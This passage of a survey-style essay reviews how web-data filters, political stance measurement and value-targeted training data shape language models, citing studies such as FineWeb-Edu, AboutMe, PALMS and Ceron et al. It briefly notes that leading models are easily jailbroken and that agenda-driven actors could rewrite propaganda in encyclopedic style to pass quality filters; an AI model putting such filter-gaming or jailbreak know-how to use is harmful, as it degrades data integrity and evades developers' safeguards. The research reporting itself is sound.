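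Other filters block pages by web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that combines a list of 4.6 million banned domains with a score for suspicious words in the address. According to Baack, the domain list came from the University of Toulouse, which maintains it mainly so that schools can control what pupils see online. A history page that quotes a slur would pass this check, but if a domain is listed by mistake, the corpus loses the whole site. Baack adds that AI developers have no widely adopted standard for how much offensive text is tolerable, and that they insist on using far more text than people could check by hand.

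### Resemblance to trusted text

To choose web pages for GPT-3, Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize text that resembled sources they already considered good. Their positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, the Reddit-based corpus that OpenAI had built for GPT-2. Their negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and combines the weights into a score. A page scored close to 1 if it resembled the trusted sources and close to 0 if it resembled the raw crawl, but nobody checked whether what it said was true.

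Brown and colleagues made the filter partly random because a fixed threshold would have kept only pages that closely resembled the trusted sources. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and occasionally a large one. It kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the page's score. With the function they used, the chance of drawing a number above x is 1/(1 + x)^α, where α controls how strict the filter is. A page with score s is therefore kept with probability 1/(2 − s)^α. Brown and colleagues set α to 9 to match the distribution of the classifier's scores for WebText.

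EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, copied the rule for its open corpus, using only pages linked from Reddit as positive examples. *The Pile* (2021) explains that the team chose α = 3 because it left them with the amount of text they needed. That setting kept 24% of the documents, whereas α = 9 would have kept 6%.

| Page's score | Chance of survival at α = 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of survival at α = 3 (*The Pile*) |
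|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 13% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 19% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

GPT-3's rule gives every page some chance of being kept, so a fact is more likely to get through if many pages mention it. A page with a score of 0 has a 1 in 512 chance of being kept. If 1,000 such pages mention the same massacre, about two of them should get through.

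Brown and colleagues also trained GPT-3 directly on the trusted sources. They used the Wikipedia text 3.4 times on average, but less than half of the Common Crawl text that passed the filter.

### Whose pages pass

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined whose writing this kind of filter lets through. OpenAI had not released its classifier, so they rebuilt it from the published description. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 2010 to 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers are a useful test because the genre stays fairly constant and each school's location can be matched to census data on wealth, education and population.

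Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated places, scored higher. Each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher when the typical home value doubled or the share of adults with degrees rose by 17 points. Articles from entirely rural areas scored about seven points lower than those from entirely urban ones, with other factors held constant. Together, these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

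However, GPT-3's acceptance rule can magnify such differences. A page that scores 0.30 has a 0.84% chance of being kept, while one that scores 0.23 has a 0.59% chance, which is about 30% lower. Gururangan and colleagues measured scores but did not simulate the acceptance step.

Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Under GPT-3's rule, a rise of that size, from 0.40 to 0.75, makes a page nine times as likely to be kept. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. A filter like this probably increases the share of political writing in a corpus, but it favours impersonal writing. A newspaper's report on a disputed election would be more likely to be kept than a villager's first-person account of being turned away from the polls.

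The scores had no clear relation to accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues ran the classifier on 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores. They also found that Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction. Such a filter is therefore a poor defence against the state-coordinated media that Waight and colleagues traced, which should pass easily because professional editors write most of it in a formal style.

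*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended the question from high school journalism, a narrow genre, to 10.3 million websites. Many sites have a page where the owners describe themselves. Lucy and colleagues extracted the owners' interests, occupations and countries from these pages, then ran one other page from each site through ten filters that developers had used. Six filters measured quality in some way, and four detected English. Because developers set different thresholds, the team simulated two extremes for most of the filters, keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages or removing only the bottom tenth.

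When only the top-scoring 10% of all pages remained, the three classifiers whose trusted examples included pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia kept between 27% and 32% of pages from news and media sites. This roughly tripled those sites' share of the corpus. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone gave its highest scores to sites about research and film. Pages by foreign correspondents, historians and mayors did well under at least one filter, while those by home inspectors and estate agents did badly. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored slightly lower.

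The study offers some of the few figures on religious text. A filter that measures how predictable a page is to a model of Wikipedia's language kept 19% of pages from church websites, and one of the English detectors kept 21%. The team's software built this category around the words "god" and "church", so the figures are probably of little use for judging how the filters treat the websites of mosques or temples.

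Some results suggest that powerful institutions do not always benefit most from filtering. Individuals' pages survived more often than organisations' pages under nearly every filter, perhaps because many organisations' pages are short, repetitive lists of products. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its pages' scores. Location mattered mainly for the English detectors. One of them removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, partly because many of the Eastern Asian pages contained a second language.

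More recent studies suggest that different filters disadvantage different groups. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that modern open corpora still underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) examined how often filters removed mentions of Western and post-colonial men and women. Filters that compare pages with trusted documents removed mentions of men most often, and the offensiveness of the surrounding text did not explain this pattern. The quality filters also left most of the toxic text in place.

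*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the choice of filter has only a limited effect on the overall political content of web corpora. Both findings can be true, because the balance of opinion in a corpus may stay about the same even when its writers and their style change.

### Language models that grade pages

A more recent kind of filter starts with a language model's ratings of how educational pages are. Meta and Microsoft used the technique for models whose training data they kept private. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public dataset filtered this way, called FineWeb-Edu.

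The team first had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, adding points as a page met successive criteria. They told it to focus on knowledge suited to primary and middle school so that it wouldn't give the highest grades to highly technical papers. Grading the whole web this way would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller classifier to imitate 410,000 of the grades and checked it against the other 50,000. The classifier scored 82% at separating educational pages from the rest on F1, a measure that combines missed pages with false alarms. The score measures agreement with Llama, whose grades the team treated as correct.

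The small classifier then graded every page in FineWeb, a total of 15 trillion tokens. The team rounded each grade to a whole number and kept the pages that got at least a 3. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, so the filter removed about 91% of a corpus that had already gone through several rounds of cleaning.

This filter also raises the share of civic content. Penedo and colleagues compared the topics in samples of the two corpora and found that "History, Culture, Politics" was among those whose share grew most, while the share of "Business, Finance, Law" fell. A clear lesson on how a constitution came about is the kind of page that scores a 3, but the petition, court ruling or angry pamphlet that a historian would want to read alongside it may well score lower.

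Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were worse than models trained on FineWeb at predicting tweets in African American English. They were also worse at predicting text from 4chan and Gab, two forums known for extremist posts. A filter that selects for a schoolbook style reduces both kinds of text, so a developer who wants less extremist text also gets less African American English. The filter also changed some stereotypes without removing them. The strongest associations in FineWeb linked religious words with dating, while FineWeb-Edu associated "man" with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy".

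Whether the grades measure educational value or only style is a question that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested directly. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had another language model rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. They then graded both versions. The average FineWeb-Edu grade rose from 1.19 to 1.49. For about 7% of the pages, the rewriting turned a rejection into an acceptance. (The paper's summary gives 7% for FineWeb-Edu, while its detailed results give 6%, and between 5% and just over 7% for the three classifiers it tested.)

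An error of seven pages in a hundred is large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of the text, because rewriting every page would expand the accepted set by a large fraction. Grades rose in all 26 subject areas examined. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a rewritten page can be clearer and therefore teach better. The model that did the rewriting may also have changed some of the content despite its instructions.

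Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked master's students to grade 100 pages by the same criteria as Llama. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The researchers had picked the pages whose grades changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. Still, the gap suggests that the language model's grades are part of the problem and that the small classifier learns it from them.

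For contested history, a page's chances of being kept therefore depend partly on how well its author can write in the style the filter favors. A ministry can hire someone to rewrite its version of the founding as an encyclopedia entry, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people with an agenda could exploit this weakness. A village association that posts its members' memories is unlikely to know that the filter exists. The classifier also processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so unless a developer splits long pages, it would score the museum's 1,200-token page on less than half of its text.

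### The defence from benchmark scores

Developers can say that they favor no group or viewpoint and keep whatever text produces the best test scores. This is true of some filters, such as FineWeb's basic rules. To design them, Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, and derived 16 candidate rules. They trained small models to test these rules and chose the three that improved the scores most. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

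The older filters each began with someone's idea of good text. Google's developers used the blocklist to remove offensive language from C4. Brown and colleagues matched their rule to WebText and judged the result by how well a model predicted samples of other text. EleutherAI set the strictness of its filter according to how much data it wanted.

Filtering improves capability. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The FineWeb model scored 33% and 46%. Training on FineWeb-Edu also produced an MMLU score of 33.6% after 38 billion tokens, while training on the next-best open corpus took about 300 billion to reach that level. A developer who didn't filter this way would have to pay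 for far more computing to get the same result.

However, the filter's choices suit these tests, because pages that explain school subjects help a model pass exams in those subjects. Penedo and colleagues chose a minimum grade of 3 as the best compromise between performance on such exams and on tests like HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. A developer who cared more about everyday scenes could reasonably have chosen a different minimum.

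MMLU includes history and government, but each question has a single correct answer, so a model gets credit for facts that textbooks agree on but not for describing two defensible accounts of democracy. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compares training mixtures using 20 benchmarks that cover common sense, science, logical inference and word meaning. If a filter discarded every page about the minority in the museum's country, the scores on these tests would probably not change, and a developer who relied on them would have no warning of the loss.

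Stricter filtering does not always raise scores. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text filtered at six levels of strictness, all less strict than GPT-3's. Average accuracy on 13 tasks first rose and then fell, and on almost every task the strictest filter was not the best. Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working once people optimise for it. A very strict filter keeps pages that share superficial features with the trusted examples, whether or not they are good. In support of this, Gao found that the proportion of text resembling books held steady under mild filtering and dropped sharply under strict filtering.

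*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares looser alternatives with standard filters, one of which keeps only 13% of the data. It concludes that pre-training is "surprisingly resilient" to poor text. If this holds for the largest models, there is less reason to discard most web text, at least for developers who can afford to train on more of it.

Fan and colleagues, working with models of at most a billion parameters, found that strict educational filtering can preserve accuracy in science while making a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. This would be a bad tradeoff for history and politics, because a model that lacks a fact should at least have low confidence in its answer. They also found that some benchmarks poorly predicted how models would perform after further training on instructions, so a filter that leads to higher scores on those benchmarks may not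 produce a better assistant.

Benchmark scores are therefore a strong reason to filter, but a much weaker reason to choose one particular filter. FineWeb replaced a C4 punctuation rule that removes 30% of the tokens with one that removes 10%, and its new rules together gave better scores than C4's. The Olmo team ranks pages within each topic, so a general preference for news or science can't crowd out other subjects, though the ranking still favours one style within a topic.

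When two filters score about equally well, a developer can compare whose pages each one removes. Gururangan and colleagues proposed a shared collection of tests for this purpose. The comparison would take little computing time. Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 hours of processor time to grade all of FineWeb, and at that speed, grading the sampled pages from the 10.3 million AboutMe websites would take about two hours.

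## How political content in training data relates to what models say

A filtered corpus still contains arguments about taxes, migration and minority rights, and the people who write them do not split evenly between the sides. To find out whether a model's answers reflect that imbalance, researchers measure stance, meaning consistent support for or opposition to a policy, in both the documents and the answers. Ceron and three colleagues did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, first posted in September 2025 and since revised. They could only study models whose developers publish the training data, which excludes the leading commercial ones.

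### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues chose the models Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because their training data do not overlap. Four of the six datasets they examined are pre-training corpora. Olmo 3 was trained on Dolma 3 (pre-training) and the smaller Dolmino 3 (mid-training), Falcon 2 on RefinedWeb, and Pythia on the Pile. The other two come from Olmo's post-training. One contains example answers for the model to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), and the other pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation).

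The team randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the other datasets, except for the preference pairs, which it used in full. It excluded code, mathematics and text that a language detector did not identify as English. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each remaining document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the team used the other model's label. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, the team used Gemma's label.

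| Dataset | Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
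| Preference pairs | Olmo 3 preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of the pre-training documents and 2.46% of the post-training documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents were more common in every dataset. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was highest in the example answers, which developers control far more closely than web text, although that ratio is based on only 523 right-leaning documents.

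The classifier makes many mistakes. In a test on 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, often labelling the ones it missed as neutral. It did better on 145 political documents from Olmo's training data, finding 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Because it missed more left-leaning text in both tests, left-leaning documents probably outnumber right-leaning ones by more than the table shows. If it missed documents in Dolma 3 at the same rates as news articles, the ratio of 1.77 would rise to about 2.25.

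The overall share of political documents is less certain, because the classifier mistook 14% of the neutral news articles for political ones. Its error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since it marked only about 5% of the pre-training documents as political. But even if it mislabeled only 1% of non-political pages, those errors would make up almost a fifth of the documents it marked as political.

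### From documents to a stance score

A document can lean left without taking a position on a particular policy, so Ceron and colleagues also scored the text on eight policy issues. GPT-5.4 mini classified each document as supporting a policy, opposing it or doing neither. On 200 documents that two people had labelled, its precision (the share of its labels that were correct) averaged 78%, and its recall (the share of the correct labels that it found) averaged 84%. Agreement between the two people averaged 0.65, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and it was lowest for budget cuts.

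A corpus's stance score on a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum, or (S − O)/(S + O). If 30 documents support free childcare and 10 oppose it, the score is 20/40, or 0.5. It would also be 0.5 with 3,000 documents against 1,000, so the score captures the balance of opinion and ignores the amount. Neutral documents do not count. Applied to the team's counts for RefinedWeb, the formula gives these scores:

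| Policy | Support | Oppose | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Expanded welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
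| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The team counts support for the first four policies as left-leaning and support for the last four as right-leaning. By that measure, RefinedWeb leans left on all eight, though only barely on migration.

The team scored the models using 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for an expanded welfare state. Each statement came in six wordings, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning, which lower the score of a model that agrees with everything. The team combined the wordings with 12 sets of instructions and ran each combination 30 times, producing 2,160 answers per statement and more than half a million per model. It then averaged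 the answers into a score from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support.

Most of the models supported the four left-leaning policies and opposed free markets, budget cuts and limits on migration. They had little preference on law and order. Unlike most of the models, Pythia slightly tended to support restrictive migration policy.

### What a correlation over eight issues can show

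Each model and each dataset has eight scores, one per issue. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. Across seven pairings of a model with data from its own training, Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88. It was 0.92 for the Olmo base model and Dolma 3, 0.96 for the fine-tuned Olmo model and its example answers, and 0.88 for Falcon and RefinedWeb. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because the model gave many invalid answers. Because there are only eight issues, even Falcon's result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98.

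A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the scores. If a model's scores were all a tenth of its corpus's scores, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the model would hardly lean at all.

The way the team named the issues also makes a high correlation more likely. Four are left-wing policies and four are right-wing ones, so anything that leans left throughout gets four positive and four negative scores. A model that scored 0.5 on each left-wing policy and −0.5 on each right-wing one would have learned nothing about which issues RefinedWeb's writers feel strongly about, yet its scores would correlate with the RefinedWeb scores above at 0.91, higher than Falcon's real figure. The study is therefore good evidence that the corpora and the models lean the same way, but weak evidence that models reproduce the balance of opinion on each issue.

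The correlations also can't link a model's answers specifically to its own training data, because the pre-training corpora are too similar. Their scores correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon did not train on the Pile, but that last figure means its answers must correlate with the Pile's scores at between 0.84 and 0.91. Because of this similarity, the team concluded that filters have little effect on a corpus's overall politics, although it found real differences in strength on foreign policy and free markets.

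Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations are not causal. The kind of people who write most of the English web may also write the example answers and the developers' instructions, so a model could lean the same way as its corpus without having learned that from it. To rule this out, researchers have to change the training text and hold everything else constant.

### Court cases, C4 and partisan news

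*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) makes a finer comparison than one based on eight broad issues. It uses 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and gun control, for which political scientists had already surveyed the American public. Xu and colleagues searched five open corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. They then asked eight models for their own view of each case, 30 times per model.

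Two versions of an earlier Olmo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. These correlations are lower than those Ceron and colleagues found, but more convincing because they cover four times as many questions. Most of the models showed no significant correlation with the public's answers, so they had not learned average American opinion.

The similarity between corpora also complicates these results. Six of the eight models, including some that had not trained on all three corpora, correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. Some comparisons with people were also inconclusive. Llama 3 70B correlated with RedPajama at 0.53 and with Democratic voters at 0.48, a difference that Xu and colleagues could not distinguish from noise.

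*From Data to Model in Bias* (You et al., 2026) examined 15 political topics in C4 and found a strong progressive lean on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economic topics. The economic finding doesn't fit well with the RefinedWeb counts, where almost three documents oppose free markets for every one that supports them. Both studies found the lean on social questions, but they used different corpora, topics and labelling methods, so it is unclear which economic result is more typical of the web.

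*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment that changed the training text. The researchers built six corpora of similar size from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text on news sites and Reddit, then continued the pre-training of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus. They gave the models the political compass test before and after this training. The test has 62 statements and places the respondent on an economic and a social scale, each running from −10 to 10.

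The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (mildly conservative) to −3.03 (mildly liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

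The shifts also affected tasks other than giving opinions. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. Versions with left-leaning training were slightly better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ people, and those with right-leaning training were slightly better at detecting hatred of white people. Both were also less likely to flag misinformation from media that shared their leaning. The team had already removed hateful posts from the corpora, so a filter for offensive text would not have prevented these differences.

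Unlike the correlations, the experiment shows that political text can cause a model to lean politically. It doesn't show how much of a current model's leaning comes from such text, because both models are tiny by today's standards and were trained on the partisan text last.

### Why blocking has not tipped the balance to the right

Right-leaning news outlets block AI crawlers far less often than left-leaning ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that right-leaning text dominates the training data, because the balance also depends on how many outlets each side has and how much they publish. Ceron and colleagues searched the web addresses of their documents for 94 of the most visited American news outlets. They classed 74 as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning, according to whether each outlet published more left-slanted or right-slanted articles.

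If the 74 outlets blocked crawlers at the rate Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured for left-leaning outlets, and the 20 at the rate for right-leaning ones, about 59 and 19 would remain open, a ratio of about three to one. Many of the 74 are probably mainstream newspapers that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti would class as neutral, the group with the highest blocking rate. Even if all 74 blocked at the neutral rate of 58%, 31 would remain open, still well above the 19.

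Left-leaning outlets supplied 86% of the matched documents in RefinedWeb and 85% in Dolma 3. The team calls this estimate "classifier-free", which is not quite accurate, since the team describes counting only documents that the classifier had marked as left or right.

EleutherAI released the Pile, and Falcon's developers released RefinedWeb, before OpenAI announced that publishers could block GPTBot, so the wave of blocking could not have affected either corpus. The two newer corpora, Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, have the smallest left-leaning majorities, which would be expected if blocking had begun to remove text from left-leaning and centrist newspapers. But their filters also differ from those of the older corpora, which could explain the smaller majorities equally well.

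Most political writing on the web appears outside these newspapers. The 94 outlets account for at most about a third of the politically engaged documents in RefinedWeb and a fifth of those in Dolma 3. The rest could come from smaller news sites, blogs, campaign groups, universities and churches, whose blocking practices may be quite different.

### What a Western left-right scale misses

The instructions to Ceron and colleagues' classifier define the left as "Democratic/progressive" and the right as "Republican/conservative". They list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one, although the former is the tax's name in American law. The classifier applies these definitions to every English document, including Indian reports about Narendra Modi's party, which were common enough to form their own topic.

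The museum's page on its republic's founding would probably be labelled left-leaning, because it criticises the exclusion of a minority and the instructions list social justice as a progressive cause. That label would be wrong if the country's conservative party represents the minority. The page's main claim, that the founding was only half democratic, would not affect the stance scores much, because none of the eight issues concerns what counts as a democracy.

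The method can similarly miss propaganda in state-coordinated media. An article that praises the wisdom of a country's leader may take no clear position on any of the eight policies, so the classifier could label it neutral, as it does centrist arguments, recipes and football results. A corpus could therefore be perfectly balanced between left and right and still contain a lot of one government's propaganda.

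The political compass test includes a statement about the form of government, which is that a one-party state avoids arguments that delay progress. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-2 defended elections in response, while the largest GPT-3 model strongly agreed with the statement. But they concede that the test focuses on Western debates and that critics have accused it of vague wording and a libertarian bias.

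Lim and Röttger (2026) tested models in English and Chinese for *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They found that a model's country of origin predicted differences on American governance and foreign policy better than the test language did. They conclude that researchers need to measure political bias separately for each language and context. A model's score on European voting questions in English is a poor guide to how it would describe a land dispute in Hindi.

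### Which stage of training matters most

Ceron and colleagues trace the direction of a model's political leaning to pre-training. The Olmo base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant. Its correlation with the training data rose only from about 0.91 to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Post-training mostly made the leaning stronger. The example answers took a significantly stronger stance than the pre-training corpora on five of the eight issues, and the preference pairs did so on three.

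In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed the changes during post-training itself. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and saved copies as training went on. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early and by a lot, and the direction depended on the examples. After training on WildChat, whose answers come from ChatGPT, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the neutral share barely moved and support for immigration rose by 15 points. These shifts match the datasets, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples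 were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer who picks WildChat may adopt OpenAI's caution about politics without deciding to.

Preference optimisation usually changed much less, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets tend to differ in style and length but take the same position. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which understates it for some topics. On climate change, one method raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points, more than Alpaca did for immigration.

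To see whether the method or the data was responsible, the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was preferred. When the opposing answer was preferred, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. Another method, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, had almost no effect in either direction.

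The two studies therefore agree that supervised fine-tuning shapes a model's political stance more than ordinary preference optimisation does. They don't settle whether it also has more influence than pre-training, because Bhatia and colleagues did not study pre-training. Xu and colleagues found no link between Olmo's views and its post-training data, but this is weak evidence because the two post-training datasets contained relevant documents for only 15 and 10 of the 32 cases.

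*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) concludes, contrary to Ceron and colleagues, that post-training introduces geopolitical bias. It compares seven base models from developers in the United States, France and China with their chat versions, using multiple-choice questions about international conflicts in three languages. It also concludes that the language of the question can amplify the bias. Rozado, who publishes the newsletter *Rozado's Visual Analytics*, compared policy recommendations and got a result between these two views. Base models' recommendations already leaned left, but generally less than chat models' did.

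Part of this disagreement may come from the difficulty of questioning a base model, which often doesn't answer the question. Suppose a base model has a real stance of 0.6 on some issue, on a scale where 0 is neutral, but gives a meaningful answer only a fifth of the time and otherwise answers at random. Its measured score will be about 0.12. If post-training teaches it to answer properly every time, the score rises to 0.6, and post-training appears to have created the leaning. This could explain a leaning that grows stronger but not one that changes direction, so cases where a base model and its chat version take opposite sides are the most useful for settling the dispute.

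The leaning may also come from sources other than political text. One possible source is the judgement of the people companies hire to rate answers, a suggestion that Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* attributes to the researcher Shibani Santurkar. Another is training for accuracy. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, to score true statements above false ones. The models came to favour left-leaning statements even when the training data contained nothing explicitly political, and differences in style explained little of the effect. Model size also seems to matter. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that open models' answers to a German voting questionnaire all leaned left, and that larger models leaned more strongly.

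Experiments that varied pre-training text give the most direct evidence that this text can affect a finished assistant. Waight and colleagues found that the effect of Chinese news on their Llama 2 models survived instruction training, whereas Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the effect of the text they planted. The amount and consistency of the pre-training text probably explain much of this difference, and a left-leaning majority across the whole web is more like the Chinese news than the planted text.

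Even so, a developer can change a model's political leaning without rebuilding the training data. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, cites studies in which fairly cheap fine-tuning on slanted text moved a model to the left, the centre or the right.

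## Adding text that teaches chosen values

Filters and blocked crawlers mostly change a model's values as a side effect. Developers can also write text to teach particular values and add it to the training data. Researchers have tried this at every stage, from a few dozen examples in post-training to comments included throughout pre-training.

### OpenAI's 80 examples

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison changed how GPT-3 answered sensitive questions by training it further on only 80 examples. The researchers, then at OpenAI, chose eight topics, wrote a position on each, and wrote the question for each example. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and ten covered topics the model had handled badly. A professional writer wrote the answers, which were 40 to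 340 words long, and the researchers changed any that did not fit their positions.

On politics, they wanted the model to be "Nonpartisan unless undermining human rights or law" and to oppose interference with democratic processes. On injustice, they wanted it to oppose discrimination, because "lack of a position is still a position". The two of them decided which disputes belonged in which category, and this affected whether the model was supposed to stay neutral. Among their test questions, they put "Are Democrats or Republicans better?" under politics, so the model was supposed to stay neutral, but they put "Should two men be allowed to marry?" under injustice, so neutrality was not the goal.

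Solaiman and Dennison based the positions on American and international human rights law and did not present them as universal. They suggested historical topics such as the transatlantic slave trade, the Holocaust and European colonialism, and expected these topics to have a Western bias. OpenAI's data policy kept them from publishing the 70 broad questions and answers, so outsiders cannot read the examples about history or government policy.

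The researchers trained GPT-3 models of eight sizes and compared them with the originals and with control models trained on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, scored from 1 to 5 how well the answer matched the relevant position. Training on the 80 examples raised the scores on all eight topics, with larger gains in larger models. On abuse and violence, the largest model's average rose from 2.86 to 3.93. That model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's on 12 of 18 capability tests.

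A high rating meant that an answer matched the chosen position, whether or not the position was a good one. The model had clearly generalised, since 34 of the 40 test questions were unlike any of the 80 examples. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the examples brought out views already present in GPT-3's pre-training text, and that developers could bring out nearly any position the same way. By the same reasoning, the method might work poorly for a culture that the pre-training text barely covers. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) welcomes the human involvement but warns that the values and experiences of the engineers, writers and raters all affect the result.

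### The case for starting earlier

Solaiman and Dennison added values to a model that had finished pre-training. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that this order is a historical accident. Early models were so weak that developers worked only on making them more capable, and later added values to the existing process. Because a model learns most of its patterns of reasoning in pre-training, Aydin and colleagues consider the later corrections superficial. As evidence, they cite how easily people can still jailbreak leading models, or get around their restrictions with a clever prompt.

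One proposal, called "model raising", would include values in the training text from the first token. Everything in the corpus would be presented as the experience of a single "I", with a line such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" introducing the novel. An encyclopedia entry on forestry might become a conversation with a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship. Training would begin with simple definitions of honesty, then move to historical examples of corruption, and finally to dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

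Such a corpus would turn history into moral instruction. Few people will object to a lesson about looking after forests, but a lesson about a disputed founding has to be told from one side's point of view.

People could not rewrite trillions of tokens by hand, so Aydin and colleagues propose having existing language models do it. A new model trained on the rewritten text would then learn the values that a company had given the rewriting model in post-training. They see this as an advantage, because the values would be harder to remove from the new model. That company would also have chosen most of the new model's values. The paper is an argument without experiments, but three later studies tested parts of the idea.

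### Stories about well-behaved AI

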